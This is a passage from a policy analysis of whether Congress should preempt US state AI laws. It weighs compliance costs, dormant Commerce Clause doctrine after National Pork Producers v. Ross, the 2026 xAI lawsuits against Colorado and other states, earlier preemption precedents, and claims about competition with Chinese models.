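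Most states have been moving away from rules of that kind. The Future of Privacy Forum found that legislators in 2025 favored disclosure over impact assessments, and that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's. Fortune (2026) reported in June that state lawmakers had stepped back from their earlier, broader attempts. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot costs little, and a company can use much the same notice in many states. If this trend continues, the cost of complying with ten state laws will be closer to the $190,000 case than the $1 million one.

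### Costs passed on by suppliers

The backers answer the point about large developers by saying that small companies depend on them. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, 63% of small businesses that used AI relied mostly or entirely on tools that other companies had built. A state rule that applies only to the supplier could still make those tools more expensive or worse.

The effect on prices should be small. If the $2 billion company in the example passed the whole $1 million on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.05%. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that many AI tools are free, so their developers have no price to raise and might stop offering free versions. They also fear that a state could block the release of a model that small companies everywhere want to build on. Either outcome would hurt small companies more than a slightly higher price, but Perault and Ramaswamy give no example of a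 state law that has caused either.

The backers' argument about open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt, is stronger. Developers cannot control where people use these models, so they cannot avoid a state's law by staying out of that state. A law without a size threshold could be a real burden for a small open-source developer, though an exemption for small developers would remove most of that burden.

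### Lost protections

The moratorium went well beyond such an exemption, since it would have freed the largest companies from the same laws too. In *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, objected that the industry had not shown that existing laws were a significant burden, and that Congress would be erasing state protections without replacing them. The backers' figures covered only what companies might pay, and subtracted nothing for the harm that state laws might prevent, such as software wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

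Richards, like Obernolte, answered that states could still enforce their general laws. This did not reassure state attorneys general. Officials from both parties campaigned against the moratorium in the summer of 2025, and when Republicans revived the idea that autumn, 36 attorneys general signed a letter urging Congress to reject it (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). They had their own powers to defend, but they would also have had to argue in court that a general law did not "regulate" AI.

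## Do interstate commerce and competition with China call for one national rule?

Congress can replace state AI laws with a national rule because companies sell AI across state lines. Besides cost, the backers give two reasons why it should. Andreessen Horowitz argues that the Constitution already restricts many state AI laws, but the 2026 court rulings on these laws have not adopted that view. OpenAI argues that state laws help China catch up. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but the backers have not shown that state laws narrowed the gap.

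### The limits on state laws

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate trade among the states. Critics of preemption can accept that this power extends to AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* agrees that AI is an interstate business, but treats this as grounds for Congress to regulate it, not for barring states from doing so.

Perault and Ramaswamy go further and argue that many state AI bills may be unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade. It stops states from unduly burdening that trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

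In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among appellate lawyers, Paul Mezzina describes the main limits:

- **Discrimination:** A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. New Jersey broke this rule when it closed its landfills to other states' garbage.
- **Pike balancing:** A law that treats everyone alike still fails if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The name comes from a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*.
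- **Conduct in other states:** A state may not directly regulate what people do elsewhere, though judges disagree about how far this limit goes.

Few AI laws openly favor local companies, so the dispute is mostly about the other two limits. Mezzina illustrates Pike balancing with an Iowa law that banned 65-foot truck trailers, the standard size in neighboring states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but the court found no good evidence that 65-foot trailers were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

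In 1989 the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects the state. If a law could break this rule merely through its practical effects on commerce in other states, many ordinary state laws would be invalid, because companies often change a product nationwide to satisfy one large state. The Court rejected that broad reading in a 2023 case about pork.

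### National Pork Producers v. Ross

California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans in-state sales of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost fell on businesses in other states. Two farm groups sued, saying that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2%, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*. The Supreme Court ruled against them.

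In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business in other states. Denning (2023) concludes that the dormant Commerce Clause no longer contains a separate rule against such effects. Mezzina, who is more cautious, thinks California's law was safe because it regulated sales in California. He says a California law against raising pigs inhumanely in Iowa would still raise serious questions, even if the pork later reached California. Perault and Ramaswamy report that a federal appeals court applied the limit on regulating business in other states in 2025, when it struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of some insulin sales between companies outside Minnesota.

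On Pike balancing, the justices split:

| Justices | Had the farm groups alleged a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it against California's reasons? | Result they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Judges can generally do so, but had no need to here | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
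| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back to the lower court |

Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that the costs were heavy but thought judges could not weigh money against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Perault and Ramaswamy wrongly write that a majority found the burden too small. Only four justices did, so the error understates their own side's support on the Court. They also overstate that support by writing that the four dissenters would have struck down the law, when the dissenters would only have sent the case back.

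Pike balancing therefore survives. Denning counts six justices who would still use it, and Barrett would join them where costs and benefits can be measured on the same scale. A safety law might be easier to weigh than Proposition 12, since judges already compared safety with cost in the Iowa case. But a company challenging an AI law would first have to show a substantial burden on interstate trade, and after *Ross* it is unclear what counts as one. Mezzina notes that lower courts may have to follow the four justices who saw no such burden where a business can change its methods, although five justices seemed to disagree.

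Gorsuch also wrote that if the harm to the pork market was as great as the farm groups predicted, Congress could preempt the law. That supports the backers' case for going to Congress, but it weakens the claim that courts should already be striking down such laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

Perault and Ramaswamy applied several factors they drew from the Supreme Court's cases to the earlier version of the RAISE Act, and thought the bill was vulnerable. They asked whether its costs clearly exceeded its benefits, how far it reached into other states, whether it made products worse or interrupted trade, and whether companies could avoid the burden.

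Perault and Ramaswamy's best point is that the bill would regulate work done outside New York. It covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A developer that trained a model in Washington State and had no New York customers could still face liability because another company used the model in New York. The developer would also have to publish information about safety work that its staff did elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy add that writing assessments of catastrophic risks could take engineers away from more routine safety problems, much as Roberts worried that Proposition 12 might harm pigs' health.

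They are less convincing on benefits. They write that the bill lacks "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI" and only requires procedures. But by their own account, the bill required developers to adopt safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and could have stopped the release of a model that created such a risk. A judge might doubt that the safeguards would work, but they are more than procedural requirements. It is also hard to say how much a law reduces the risk of a disaster that has never happened, but that uncertainty does not make the law invalid, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

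The final law's revenue threshold removes much of the argument about startups, but it does not settle how far the law reaches beyond the state. Allon Kedem, another lawyer in the a16z discussion, suggests that courts could settle this, and avoid a constitutional problem, by reading a broadly worded state law as covering only models that people use or buy in that state.

William Jay, the third lawyer, was more concerned about laws that bar developers from marketing a model until they file disclosures with the state. Filing may cost little, but if a state's ban applies nationwide, that state could delay a release in the other 49.

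### Can a developer stay out of New York?

In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch and the justices who joined him pointed out that farmers could change all their farms to comply, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have no such choice, because they cannot guarantee that nobody in a given state will use their models.

This is overstated for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can turn away customers in New York, block connections from the state and forbid business customers from offering the model there. OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold their services from China. Users can easily get around such measures, as Perault and Ramaswamy reply, but leaving is still an option unless New York would punish a developer that had made a reasonable effort to stay out. Perault and Ramaswamy cite no ruling that it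 would. Leaving New York would be expensive, as leaving California would have been for pork producers.

They are right about open-source models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Roberts described a similar problem in *Ross*, where farmers said the pork market was so interconnected that they would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. He and three other justices thought courts should weigh that burden. A small open-source developer would therefore have a plausible constitutional case against a state law that covered it, though the final RAISE Act does not cover such developers.

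### The lawsuits of 2026

The Justice Department's AI task force had instructions to challenge state laws on grounds that included interference with interstate commerce, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Its first opportunity came on 9 April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block SB 205, Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. xAI argued that the law covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and failed Pike balancing because compliance might mean retraining a model for the whole country. NetChoice also argued that the law violated the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI also raised free speech, vagueness and equal protection claims.

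The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But it left the commerce argument to xAI. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department's complaint relied only on equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. This omission does not prove that the department doubted the commerce argument, since it may have thought equal protection was better suited to challenging a discrimination law.

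A magistrate judge then suspended enforcement of the law without ruling it unconstitutional. Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly asked for the pause because legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 14 May the state replaced SB 205 with a new law that takes effect in January 2027, LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still open and enforcement still on hold in early October. xAI may now have to direct its arguments at the new law.

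In two other states, xAI has asked for injunctions and lost:

- **California:** A federal court refused in March 2026 to block a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. xAI appealed.
- **Minnesota:** xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, and the Justice Department supported it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. xAI raised only a free speech claim. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. It did not discuss whether the claim was likely to succeed, and xAI appealed.

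None of these rulings accepted the argument that a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, but none rejected it either.

### How broadly Congress has preempted before

Congress can preempt state AI laws without first getting the courts to agree, but it has to decide which laws to displace. Earlier examples offer little support for a ban as broad as Guthrie's.

The backers' best precedent is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress reduced federal control of airlines and stopped states from filling the gap. Congress has therefore preempted state law before without adding federal regulation. But the act displaced only state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States kept other laws, such as those on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licenses. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) calls the moratorium unprecedented because it covered so much state law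 and put nothing in its place. He notes that federal law on medical devices also preempts broadly, but comes with a detailed federal system for regulating them.

Congress usually took decades to work out how to divide regulatory power with the states. Electricity, for example, was first regulated by cities, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate electricity sales, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn that line sensibly in the first years of electric power.

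He concedes that waiting has a downside, because a bad early law can be hard to undo and Congress may struggle to pass a series of narrow fixes. He also thinks the federal government should be the main regulator of frontier AI development. But he would have Congress preempt state laws only on matters it regulates itself. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information, for example, it could preempt state laws that require the same thing, but leave state laws on self-driving cars alone.

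The White House's March 2026 framework instead uses a test of "undue burdens". Just Security objects that the phrase has no settled meaning in preemption law. It comes from Pike balancing, where judges weigh a state law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. The White House version concerns burdens on AI and does not mention benefits. A state law could therefore pass the Pike test and still be preempted because it slowed the use of AI. Congress is free to choose that standard, but companies could spend years in court finding out which state laws still applied to them, prolonging the uncertainty that the backers want a national rule to end.

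### Competition with China

In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so compliance would slow the American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Andreessen Horowitz adds that people will turn to foreign products if regulation holds American ones back.

Lehane is probably right about enforcement against developers. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no office or property in the United States. But many state laws regulate the businesses that use AI. Colorado can sue a local employer over biased hiring software whether the underlying model is Chinese or American.

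If Congress gave every developer the same duties that states impose now, American companies would still be easier to punish than Chinese ones. The federal government has tools that states lack, such as import restrictions and control over federal purchasing. Those tools are a reason for federal action against risky Chinese products, but Congress would not need to remove state laws to use them.

Whether compliance slows American developers much is less clear. Legal costs are small compared with the revenue of the largest companies, so a delayed release would do more harm. A delay could matter a great deal because the race is close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight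 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The two estimates measure different abilities, so they do not show that the gap halved between October and December.

By Raschka's figures, American companies might lose their lead if a state could hold up their releases for three months. But California's SB 53 does not make developers wait for the state's approval before a release.

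Andreessen Horowitz is right that American businesses will use foreign models. Many already do, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) says companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. State regulation is not among those reasons. It could contribute indirectly by making American models more expensive, but probably not by much.

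State laws could do more damage to American open-weight models. Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, and the Chinese model Kimi about three months behind. A business that wants to download and adapt a model can already get a better one from China. If fear of liability in some state led American developers to stop publishing their weights, more of these businesses would choose Chinese models. Congress could address that risk by protecting open-weight developers specifically. The House chairmen recommended building up American open models and keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

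Chinese developers also face binding rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to control what their models produce. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. The backers could reply that these are national rules, so Chinese companies do not face a patchwork like the American one. The 2023 rules also apply to services for the public in China, so they burden a company less when it publishes a model for Americans to download.

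China's progress shows that developers can advance quickly under binding rules, although the rules may still have burdened them. Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American companies do not isolate the effect of state laws, because chips, spending and research talent also affect it. Better evidence that state laws help Chinese competitors would be a case in which a developer delayed, weakened or withdrew an American model because of a state law and customers then switched to a Chinese one.
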